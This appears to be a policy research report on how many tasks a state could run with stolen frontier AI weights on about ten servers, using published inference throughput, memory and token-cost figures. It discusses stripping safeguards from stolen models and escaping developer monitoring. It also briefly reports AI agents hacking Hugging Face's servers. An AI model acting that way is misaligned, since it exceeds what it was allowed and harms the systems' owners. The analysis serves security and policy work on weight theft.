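# Uses of a stolen frontier AI model that need only a few running copies

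## What a weight thief gets, and why chips are said to matter afterwards

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), describes them as the billions of parameters that represent the model's knowledge. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. The developers of the strongest models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep those models' weights secret, which makes the files worth stealing.

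A foreign state that stole such a file would still need chips to run it. Defenders of the US controls on chip exports to China therefore argue that the controls would keep much of their effect even after a theft. That depends on what the thief wants the model for, because some uses seem to need very little computing. The most likely examples are intelligence targeting, cyber operations by elite units, advice to weapons designers, and study of the stolen model itself.

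### Weights, tokens and sessions

During training, the developer runs huge amounts of data through the model and adjusts its weights until the output improves. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, and the weights stay fixed. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which also serve as a rough measure of how much work it does. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word memo comes to about 400 tokens.

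Inference happens on servers. A server is usually one machine with eight AI chips, and its throughput is the number of tokens it reads or writes per second. A copy is one set of weights loaded onto a server, or onto several if the model is too big for one. Each copy handles many sessions at once. A session is a single conversation or a single agent at work, and an agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools and reading the results. The "AI workers" in policy writing are sessions, so a state with five copies has many more than five workers.

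*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts the size of frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time, in the terabytes. A stolen file of that size fits on ordinary storage drives and costs almost nothing to copy, and the same file can run on one server or ten thousand. Each additional chip, however, has to be made in a factory, so a government that controls the factories or the sales can still withhold chips after a theft.

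### What the thief gains

The RAND study, which followed an interim version in 2023, was the first full statement of the problem. It drew on interviews with 32 people, including national security officials, security staff at the leading AI companies and specialists in insider threats. It sorted attackers into five grades of capability and defences into five security levels.

RAND concentrated on weights because they are the product of everything the developer has spent on computing, training data and improvements in method. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens for models of that generation. (RAND converts this to about $0.0065 per word, but must have meant per thousand words.) At half a cent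 per thousand tokens, GPT-4's training bill would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of use.

Dollar prices make the thief's position look somewhat better than it is, because they are based on a market where anyone with money can rent chips. A state under export controls may have the money and still be short of servers. Counting tokens and servers gives a better idea of what such a state could do.

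The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported the accounts. CBS News points out that Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees. When a state runs stolen weights on its own machines, the developer can't see how they are used. The state can also give the model secret material without sending that material to a foreign company, which an intelligence service may value more than the money saved on training.

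The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that thieves could also remove a model's safeguards, and would face none of the legal, reputational or commercial pressures that push companies to deploy models safely. An episode from 2026 shows how refusals can hinder even legitimate users. After OpenAI agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's investigators tried to use leading closed models to reverse-engineer what had happened. The models' guardrails misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, CBS News reports, so the company used open-weight models instead. A state that held the closed models' weights could have removed the guardrails and kept using those models.

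The victim also cannot take the model back. Bengio and colleagues make this point about weights that developers publish on purpose, but it applies equally to stolen weights held by a foreign government. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) conclude in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the US government may be much less able to respond once a powerful system's weights have leaked, so protection has to be in place before the system exists.

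*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, calls possession of the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". This seems about right for using the model as it stands, but it is too strong as a description of the thief's whole position. The developer also has the data, the code and the people who know what went wrong during training, and with those it can train the next model.

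### What the thief lacks

Besides the weights, RAND names only two things that a thief needs: computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which determines how the weights fit together. RAND thinks the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is a small piece of information that many employees need to know. That would leave chips as the only serious shortage, and RAND does not consider even that much of an obstacle, since it calls abuse of a stolen model "eminently feasible". But RAND was asking whether a thief could abuse the model at all, not how much work a state could get out of it.

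RAND's list probably leaves out too much. Serving a very large model efficiently takes skilled engineers, and RAND includes the engineers who optimise efficiency among the staff who must know the architecture. The thief has to supply its own. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a model from a system, which is the model joined to the other software that makes it useful. A weights file contains only the model. These gaps look modest for China, where companies already build and run strong models. One of them, Moonshot, claims "frontier-level performance" in some categories for its open-weight Kimi K3, but concedes that the model trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The missing engineers would be a much larger problem for a state without such an industry.

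The stolen file also stays as it was when it was taken, while the developer goes on training new models. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had a stronger model, "Model 2", which it did not plan to release. It told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions for internal use (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Someone who had stolen only the models on sale would have had to break in again to get Model 2.

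Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by a year or less. If that gap persists, a thief who took the leading model and didn't train it further would have a better model than the free alternatives for up to about a year. The thief could train it further, but that takes chips and skill.

### The record of thefts

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. This seems slightly inconsistent with RAND's statement that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked and could not be recovered. RAND's notes cite a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both models leaked onto the open internet, but a state that stole a model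 for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

The finding still appears to hold in late 2026. The closest thing to a counterexample is a lapse in access control that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. An unintended access path stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. The Next Web reviewed the disclosure in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* and accepted the company's statement that nobody took model weights.

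In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models. The report finds, among other things, that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. This kind of extraction normally means distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another's output. Distillation requires access to the other model's answers but not its weights. The report also has a classified annex, so the public record may be incomplete.

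Recent reporting is more about how vulnerable AI companies are to theft than about actual thefts. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarised the same report more harshly, placing both companies below level 3 and describing them as insufficiently protected against sophisticated government hackers.

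People who work on the problem take the danger seriously. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked the field's tasks by importance. Their top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security, so the ranking deserves somewhat less weight. Still, the absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the victim may never know.

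### The claim and the objection

The argument for chip controls after a theft has three steps:

1. A determined state can probably steal the weights of a leading model.
2. What it gains from them depends on how many sessions it can run, and so on how many chips it has.
3. Controls on chips therefore still limit what it gains, even if the stolen model is as good as the best one its rival has.

This is the deployment-scale rationale. It is clearly strong when the aim is to use AI across an economy or an army. If two countries have the same model but one has a hundred times as many chips, that country can do much more work with it.

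The objection is to the second step. Automating the paperwork of a whole province takes a great many sessions, but a weapons laboratory with a few dozen people asking hard questions may need hardly any, so a stolen model could be useful to it even without the chips to run many copies. If the most damaging uses are like the laboratory's, a state can get most of what it wanted by stealing the model and buying or smuggling a few machines.

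In this report, a small fleet means up to ten servers, or about eighty chips. The exact cut-off is a convention, but a fleet of this size fits in one room and is tiny compared with the data centres that AI companies build. A use is low-volume if it delivers most of its value on a small fleet. Chips are binding for a use if more of them would give the user appreciably more of what they want.

### Four questions to ask of each use

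The number of results a thief can get each day equals the tokens the fleet can process in a day divided by the tokens each result takes. Suppose a fleet processes ten billion tokens a day. It can produce a million results a day if each takes ten thousand tokens, but only ten if each takes a billion. A short question and answer is no longer a good guide to how much computing a use requires. Bengio and colleagues describe large gains from inference-time scaling, which means letting a model spend more computing on intermediate steps before it answers. The same stolen weights can therefore perform better for an owner with more chips, even on a single question.

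Uses of a stolen model can be limited by things other than chips. An intelligence service needs sources to feed the model and people to check its output, and a weapons designer needs experiments. If one of these runs short before chips do, extra servers will sit idle. A few running copies are then enough, though the model may also achieve less than its abilities suggest.

The value of a stolen model depends on how much it adds to what the state could use anyway: its own models, open-weight ones, and whatever it has distilled from American systems. If a free model does the job nearly as well, the theft has changed little, and we can learn little from that use about chip controls after a theft. The theft matters a good deal when the job requires the best model, or one that doesn't refuse requests and isn't monitored by a foreign company.

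**Would more chips add much?** A use that can run on ten servers may still benefit enormously from a thousand. A small fleet might find one weakness in one network in an afternoon, but a state may want weaknesses in every network its rival depends on. In that case, the small fleet gives the state a real capability, but chip controls still deny it most of what it could have had. The objection is strongest where returns flatten early, so that going from ten servers to a hundred adds almost nothing.

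## How much one server can produce: DeepSeek's published figures

AI companies rarely publish how many tokens each of their servers can process. The fullest account comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. In early 2025, its *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* reported a full day of traffic for two of its models, V3 and R1. Both have 671 billion parameters, but R1, unlike V3, reasons at length before it answers.

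### One day at DeepSeek

The figures cover the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. The service used 226.75 servers on average and 278 at its peak, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At night DeepSeek moved some of the servers to research and training. In that time the models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the day would have cost $87,072, or about 52 cents per million tokens written. RAND's estimate from a year earlier works out at just under $5 per million.

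Dividing the tokens written by the average number of servers gives 741 million per server per day, or about 8,600 a second. DeepSeek's headline figure is higher, at 14,800 a second, because it covers only the servers that write answers. DeepSeek uses separate servers for reading the prompt (prefill) and for writing the answer token by token (decoding). A prefill server read about 73,700 tokens a second, and a decoding server wrote about 14,800. At those rates, the day's reading would have kept about 95 servers busy and the writing about 131. The total is almost exactly the number of servers DeepSeek says it used, so the published figures are at least consistent with each other.

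The reading figure slightly overstates the hardware's performance. For 342 billion of the 608 billion tokens read (56%), the system had already processed the same text in an earlier prompt and only had to fetch the stored result from disk.

Each session received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so a decoding server must have been generating about 700 answers at once. DeepSeek spread each decoding copy of the model over 18 servers, which means a single copy was handling more than 12,000 sessions.

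For rough calculations, 10,000 output tokens per second is a fair figure for one server running a model of this size in a large, well-run service. A thief with ten servers would probably get less from each.

### Whether the model fits

A chip can work quickly only with weights that are in its own memory, so the first requirement is room. The sum is simple:

memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

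Each parameter takes two bytes at 16-bit precision, one byte at 8-bit and half a byte at 4-bit. Most of the working memory is a cache of intermediate results, which the server keeps for every token of every open session.

For example, Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 has one trillion parameters, according to CoreWeave, a cloud company that serves it. Some Nvidia chips have 141 gigabytes of memory each, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes.

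| Storage per parameter | Size of the weights | Room left on a 1,128 GB server |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2,000 GB | Does not fit |
| 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 128 GB |
| 4 bits | 500 GB | 628 GB |

Real 4-bit files are slightly larger because they also hold scaling factors. At 8 bits the model fits but leaves little room for sessions, so operators generally choose 4 bits. *Running Kimi K2.6 on H200*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips, lists 15 configurations on 141-gigabyte chips, all using 4-bit weights. Baseten's *Kimi K2 Thinking at 140+ TPS on NVIDIA Blackwell* describes an earlier trillion-parameter Kimi model running on one server with eight newer B200 chips, also at 4 bits.

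The same calculation shows when a model needs more than one server. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits, and SemiAnalysis used several servers to run it on the H200. Even DeepSeek's V3, at 671 gigabytes in 8-bit form, is too big for a server of eight 80-gigabyte H800s. The instructions for Huawei's chips in *DeepSeek R1*, from the open-source serving software vLLM, call for either one server with sixteen 64-gigabyte processors or two servers with eight each.

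Fewer bits can make a model less accurate, though the loss seems small when engineers do the conversion well. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-bit version of R1 on 16 benchmarks and got scores close to those of DeepSeek's official service. This result covers only 8 bits, so a thief who needed to go down to 4 would have to test the converted model.

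OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their leading closed models, so any estimate for a stolen one is a guess. A model with five trillion parameters would take 2,500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Each copy would need three servers, and a small fleet could hold three copies. With ten trillion parameters, each copy would need five servers, and the fleet could hold two copies. Size alone probably wouldn't prevent a small fleet from running a frontier model, but a larger model would leave less memory for sessions.

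Long documents use up that room quickly. *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), from LMSYS, which publishes work on another open-source serving system called SGLang, gives measurements for a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters. It ran on Nvidia's H20, a chip with much less computing power than the H800. One server had room for one session with a million tokens in memory, and two servers together had room for four because they needed only one set of weights. DeepSeek designed this model to keep its cache small, so a stolen model with a larger cache would handle fewer long sessions.

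### Why servers do better together

To generate a token, a chip has to move weights from its memory to its processors, and this usually takes longer than the calculation. If a hundred sessions each need their next token, the chip can load the weights once and use them for all hundred. Engineers call this batching, and it is why a busy server produces far more tokens than one with a single user.

Most large models, including V3, now use a design called a mixture of experts, which needs especially big batches. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them (eight out of 256 in V3). Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that a single token activates 37 billion parameters, but different requests activate different experts, so the chips have to load more of the model for a moderate batch than for a single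 token. The saving from batching comes only when there are enough requests to give each expert several tokens at a time.

DeepSeek solves this by spreading the experts over many servers. Each chip then holds only a few experts, which leaves more memory for sessions, and each expert processes tokens from thousands of sessions together. The smallest complete version takes 22 servers, 18 for decoding and four for prefill. That is more than twice the size of a small fleet, so a thief with ten servers could not copy it unchanged.

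Batching also forces a choice between speed and volume. The more sessions share a chip, the slower each of them runs. Zuo and colleagues measured this on Huawei's chips with R1:

| Sessions per chip | Tokens per second for each session | Tokens per second for the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | about 20 | 1,943 |
| 24 | about 41 | 974 |
| 8 | about 67 | 538 |

Making each session a little over three times as fast reduced total output by almost three quarters. The loss can be much larger on other hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports a peak of 1,376 tokens a second per chip, but only 74 when each user had to receive 50 tokens a second.

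A thief with a few important questions might well accept that loss. At DeepSeek's 21 tokens a second, an agent that must write a million tokens one after another would need about 13 hours. LMSYS got 271 tokens a second from one H20 server running a single session with V4-Pro. At that speed the same job would take about an hour, though the server could do nothing else during that time.

The highest figures per server all come from servers that work in groups, and a server working alone can produce far less. *NVIDIA H20 (8x)* (2025), a small vendor's benchmark, tested a single server running DeepSeek's V3.1. One session got 38 tokens a second, and the highest total was 865, with 64 sessions at once. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 5,700 tokens a second per server for R1 on the H20 clusters of Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. That is more than six times as much from similar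 hardware. Some of the difference is probably due to better software and bigger batches, since the vendor tested a much lighter load than Ant's servers carried.

Small buyers may have a way around this problem. Nvidia also sells racks of 72 chips connected by a fast internal network. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) explain in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that traffic between experts can stay on this network, whereas ordinary eight-chip servers have to send it over slower links. Running Kimi K2.6 at about 60 tokens a second for each user, SemiAnalysis measured 1,178 tokens a second per B200 chip in ordinary servers and 8,980 per chip in the rack. At 72 chips, one rack still counts as a small fleet. Eighty chips in one rack-like system can produce several times as much as eighty chips in scattered machines, and a limit based only on the number of chips would not account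 for this difference.

### Larger models, and Huawei's chips

The published measurements use different models, prompt lengths and speeds, so comparisons between them are rough. The table converts them all to tokens written per second for every eight chips.

| Model and parameters | Hardware | Tokens written per second, per eight chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1, 671 billion | H800, live service | 14,800 | DeepSeek |
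| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion | Huawei Ascend 910 | 15,500 | Zuo and colleagues |
| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion | H20 | 5,700 | LMSYS |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion | H20, two servers together | 4,670 | LMSYS |
| Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | H200 | about 730 | SemiAnalysis |
| Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | 72-chip Nvidia rack | about 8,000 | SemiAnalysis |

The Kimi figures are estimates, calculated as a ninth of the numbers SemiAnalysis published, because SemiAnalysis appears to count both prompt and answer tokens and its test used about 8,000 prompt tokens for every 1,000 answer tokens. The chips in that test also had to process the prompts, and they served each user at 45 tokens a second or more. The DeepSeek, Huawei and LMSYS rows exclude prompt processing and mostly allow slower sessions. These differences explain much of the gap between the H200 and the rest.

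The H20 result for V4-Pro is the most relevant to theft, because the model has more than a trillion parameters and ran on a group of only two servers with weak chips. Each server handled about 128 sessions at 36 tokens a second. LMSYS also reports that a server could process up to 8,450 tokens a second during prefill.

Those two numbers give a reasonable estimate for a small fleet. Suppose a fleet has ten servers, six writing and four reading, and its traffic resembles DeepSeek's, with about 1.6 new tokens read for each one written. Reading is then the bottleneck, and the fleet writes about 21,000 tokens a second, or 1.8 billion a day, over nearly 600 sessions. Producing the earlier example's ten billion tokens a day would take more than fifty such servers. This estimate assumes that the thief's engineers are as good as those behind the LMSYS results.

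Huawei's chips do better in these figures than their reputation might suggest. R1 on Huawei's system roughly matched DeepSeek's own output on the H800, and *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports an even higher 2,400 tokens a second per chip, with 18 servers working together. These results call for some caution because Huawei employees were testing Huawei's own product. Zuo and colleagues also had the system guess a token ahead, and assumed that 70% of the guesses would be right. The hardware was a single system of 384 chips with a very fast internal network, so a Huawei server running on its own would fall well short of these figures.

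There is less evidence from 2026. Shan and colleagues found that Huawei's software could run DeepSeek's V4 models on the day of their release, and that DeepSeek served part of its own traffic on Huawei chips from the start. They also had performance figures, but left the direct comparison with Nvidia for a later article. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had warned that throughput problems would last until the second half of the year, when new Huawei chips were due.

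Software can matter as much as the chip. When V4-Pro came out in April 2026, AMD's MI355X chip could run it at only 20 tokens a second. According to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*, engineers raised that to 2,256 within 26 days without changing the hardware. Shan and colleagues describe a fault in Nvidia's own serving software, which used the wrong internal dimension for V4-Pro. The program ran normally but produced corrupted output, and nobody noticed for about a week.

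Those engineers were working on a public model, and many companies were testing it and sharing their fixes. A state with a stolen closed model would have to do the same work in secret. If the model's architecture resembles that of an open-weight model, the state's engineers can reuse most of the existing software. If not, a server's output in the first weeks or months could be closer to what AMD got on its first day than on its twenty-sixth.

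### The comparison with a human analyst

At 10,000 tokens a second, a server writes 864 million tokens a day. An analyst who writes 2,000 words a day produces about 2,700 tokens. By this count, one server does the work of 320,000 analysts, and a small fleet does the work of more than three million. These numbers are very misleading, but they are a useful starting point for more realistic estimates.

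The first correction is for throughput. An isolated server with average software might generate 1,000 tokens a second, close to the best result in the H20 vendor's test. At that rate, the estimate falls to 32,000 analysts.

Hidden reasoning reduces the server's useful output much more, because the reader never needs most of the working notes that models like R1 produce. SemiAnalysis notes that when DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, the model's average reasoning on math competition problems grew from about 12,000 tokens per question to 23,000, while its accuracy rose from 70% to 87.5%. If a 400-token memo needs about 20,000 tokens of reasoning, only one token in fifty reaches the reader, and the server produces as much as 640 analysts. Agents that use millions of tokens on one task would lower that number much further.

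Some of the memos will be wrong or useless. If half are, the server produces as much usable text as 320 analysts.

Someone still has to find out which half. The server's 640 analyst-days of text come to 1.28 million words. A careful reviewer might get through 20,000 words a day, ten times what an analyst writes, so one server would occupy 64 reviewers and a small fleet would occupy 640. An office with twenty reviewers could not keep up with even one slow server. If it insists on checking everything, adding servers would not increase the number of reports, because reviewers are the limit. The error rate and reviewing speed are guesses, but fairly large changes in them would not alter this conclusion.

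The office could also use extra chips to run each question fifty times and compare the answers, or to let the model reason for longer, as DeepSeek did with R1. Both use more tokens to improve each report, so the reviewers have no more to read. How much this helps depends on whether quality keeps rising as the model uses more tokens, and nobody has published a measurement of that for most intelligence or weapons questions. The office could also stop checking the reports and accept the errors, which is more tempting when mistakes do little harm.

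Reading may be a better basis for comparison, since analysts read far more than they write. Each DeepSeek server read an average of about 1.2 billion new tokens a day, or 880 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours reads 120,000 words, so one server read as much as 7,300 people. This ratio is much smaller than 320,000, but it needs less discounting. An intelligence service that has collected more messages than its staff could ever open would gain a lot from having a model read each one once, even carelessly.

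These ratios don't measure analysis. An analyst's 2,000 words may rest on a week of reading and one phone call to the right person, and the important part may be a single sentence about what an adversary intends to do. A second report on the same material usually adds little, and the three-hundredth adds almost nothing. Sessions of the same model also tend to share blind spots, so 300 of them are less likely to correct each other than 300 people with different training and experience. If the model can't answer the question from the available material, running more copies will mostly produce more versions of the same wrong answer.

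## Tasks that use millions of tokens each: mathematics and software projects in 2026

A 400-token memo that takes 20,000 tokens of reasoning is still a small job. In 2026, people gave models single tasks that used millions of tokens, and one used tens of billions. A fleet that could write memos for thousands of analysts might finish only a few tasks of that size in a month.

### Where the tokens go

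The growth comes partly from hidden reasoning and partly from users running the same problem several times, which they often do because a model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. In its test of unsolved mathematics problems, Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, gives each model four attempts at a problem and up to a million tokens per attempt (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). The four attempts can total four million tokens, as much as 8,000 chat replies of 500 tokens each.

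Users also split large projects among many agents and often have some agents check the work of others. If one agent writes a change, two review it and a fourth corrects it, that change takes four sessions.

Agents also reread a great deal, because at every step the model must process the whole record so far, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of earlier steps. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record. The record reaches 200,000 tokens, but the total reading is 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 10.1 million tokens. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. With the server's cache, rereading old text takes much less computation than reading new text, but it still takes some.

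In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim of RAND gives the example of a model that used to answer in one second and now takes ten, during which nobody else can use the chips. This is a simplification, because batching lets many sessions share a chip, but a long session does take up a place in the batch for longer.

### What inference costs a thief

Sella Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote the study of weight theft, called the computing a thief still needs for inference "negligible" (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*). He was comparing RAND's price per token with the cost of producing the weights.

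Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues almost the opposite. He imagines that training stops growing at about the level of GPT-4, while developers use 100 times as much computing on each task. Stolen weights would then save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls by a factor of about four each year. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which Ord expects to cost far more than the avoided training if the model were used on anything like the scale of today's leading models.

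These views are closer than they look, because Ord is talking about use on a very large scale. At DeepSeek's rental price of $2 per chip per hour, a fleet of ten servers costs about $1.4 million a year. The $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4 would pay for that fleet for 55 years. Nevo therefore seems right about the cost for a thief who uses no more than ten servers. But it is hard to judge from his price per token what the thief gets for the money, now that one task can use a billion tokens.

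Ord also offers a rule of thumb for how much extra inference is worth. It works in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference should perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The 0.7 is a compromise between earlier estimates that ran from 0.5 to 1, under which the equivalent training could be anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations.

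The rule also gives a rough value for better weights. Suppose a state can download a free model that had a tenth as much training as the one it could steal. To match the stolen model's performance with the free one, the state would need about 27 times as much inference on every task. A state with plenty of chips might accept that, but one with ten servers would lose most of its capacity. This somewhat weakens Ord's conclusion that inference scaling makes weights less worth stealing, at least for thieves who are short of chips.

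Ord points out that someone who cares about only a few important tasks can use perhaps 100,000 times the normal amount of inference computing on each, and get results that would otherwise take a much better model. He raised this as a concern about laws that regulate models according to their training computing, but a thief could use the same approach. The main obstacle is that many methods of using extra inference stop helping at some point. Ord doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times the computing, though OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much as a smaller one.

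Sources disagree about whether the cost of each task will keep rising. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a summary of Ord's later essays attributes most of the recent gains in reasoning to much higher spending on each use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls rapidly. A thief would benefit less from this decline than other users, because some of the savings come from new models and the stolen one doesn't change.

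Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes spending more on the same task from taking on a bigger task. In a related analysis, Redwood Research found that the cost of AI relative to human labour had not risen from one frontier model to the next. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete still doubled about every three months. If this is right, a thief's copies of the model will complete fewer tasks as the tasks grow, but each task will replace more human work.

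### Unsolved problems at $300 each

The best public figures on the resources AI models use for hard intellectual work come from mathematics. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 conjectures drawn from the most interesting and difficult of these. Models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. Each attempt could cost up to $300 and last up to 72 hours, with no human help.

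A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models tested, which included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution, including failed attempts.

They then made many more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. This is what the successful ones cost:

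| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the remaining conjectures, produced nothing. The agent had already solved two problems within the limit for roughly the first $20,000, so spending eleven times as much solved two and a half times as many problems. The budgets and the agent's setup varied, so this was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that returns can diminish quickly when a user has one model and a fixed list of very hard questions.

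A better model might have solved more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them by proofs in a release of over 700 from OpenAI.

The Lean requirement probably increased the number of tokens needed for each success. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A state with good mathematicians could save tokens by having them check the 18 pages instead, though this would take up their time.

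### A million lines of code in 11 days

Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Its developers had written it in the programming language Zig, and memory errors kept causing crashes. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate the whole program into Rust, which prevents many of those errors. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and that he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

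The original had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner ran about 50 agent workflows over 11 days, with about 64 agents working at once at the peak. For each change, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The translation passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks. It also introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Anthropic's Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that the company had already shipped the translation to users.

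Sumner gives the full token count, which is rare:

| Type of token | Number | Cost at API prices |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 5.9 billion | $59,000 |
| Input reread from the cache | 72 billion | $72,000 |
| Output | 690 million | $34,500 |

He gives only the total cost, around $165,000. The split assumes prices of $10, $1 and $50 per million tokens, which reproduce that total almost exactly. The agents read about 113 tokens for every token they wrote. Cached tokens made up 92% of what they read, compared with 56% in DeepSeek's chat service, and rereading them was the largest part of the cost.

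Sumner, who works for the company that sells the model, thinks the same job would have taken three engineers about a year, so the model cost about $55,000 per engineer-year. The $55,000 figure leaves out his own time, and he spent most of the 11 days watching and correcting the workflows.

More chips would probably not have sped up the work much. Agents interfered with each other's files, and there wasn't enough disk space to give each agent its own copy of the project. A single slow search could freeze the disk for minutes, and the machine running the tests crashed several times. A thief with more chips would run into these ordinary engineering problems too.

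### From prices to tasks per month

Prices are a rough guide to computing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same $10, $1 and $50 per million tokens, but charges half as much to customers who can wait and twice as much to those in a hurry. OpenAI also sells GPT-6 Sol at a fifth of Astra's price, and some of that difference may be profit margin. Adamczewski and Bloom had a practical lesson in this. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so they used those of GPT-5.6 Sol to decide when to stop each attempt. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and attempts that had stopped at $300 had really cost $545 to $572. (Their figure of roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run therefore seems to be the intended budget. At Astra's prices the run would have cost about $37,000.)

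At Astra's prices, $300 buys six million output tokens if none of it is spent on input. If the attempts had the same mix of tokens as the Bun project, $300 bought about 1.25 million output tokens, 11 million new input tokens and 130 million input tokens read from the cache. The second estimate is probably closer for an agent that works for 15 hours.

What this means for a small fleet depends mainly on how much computing the stolen model needs per token, which outsiders don't know. Three cases cover most of the range:

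- **High:** The model runs as cheaply as DeepSeek's V4-Pro did on H20 servers, and rereading from the cache is free. The ten servers write about 54 billion tokens a month in ordinary chat use.
- **Middle:** The model needs five times as much computing per token as V4-Pro, and rereading costs a tenth as much as reading new text. Both numbers are guesses, though the second follows the usual price.
- **Low:** The developer's price contains no profit at all. A small fleet rents for about $115,000 a month, so it can do only as much work as $115,000 would buy from OpenAI.

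For comparison, a chat reply with 500 tokens of output and 800 of new input (DeepSeek's ratio) would cost about 3.3 cents at Astra's prices.

| Task | Cost in chat replies | Tasks a month, low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | 1 | 3.5 million | 20 million | 100 million |
| Answer with long reasoning | 100 | 35,000 | 200,000 | 1 million |
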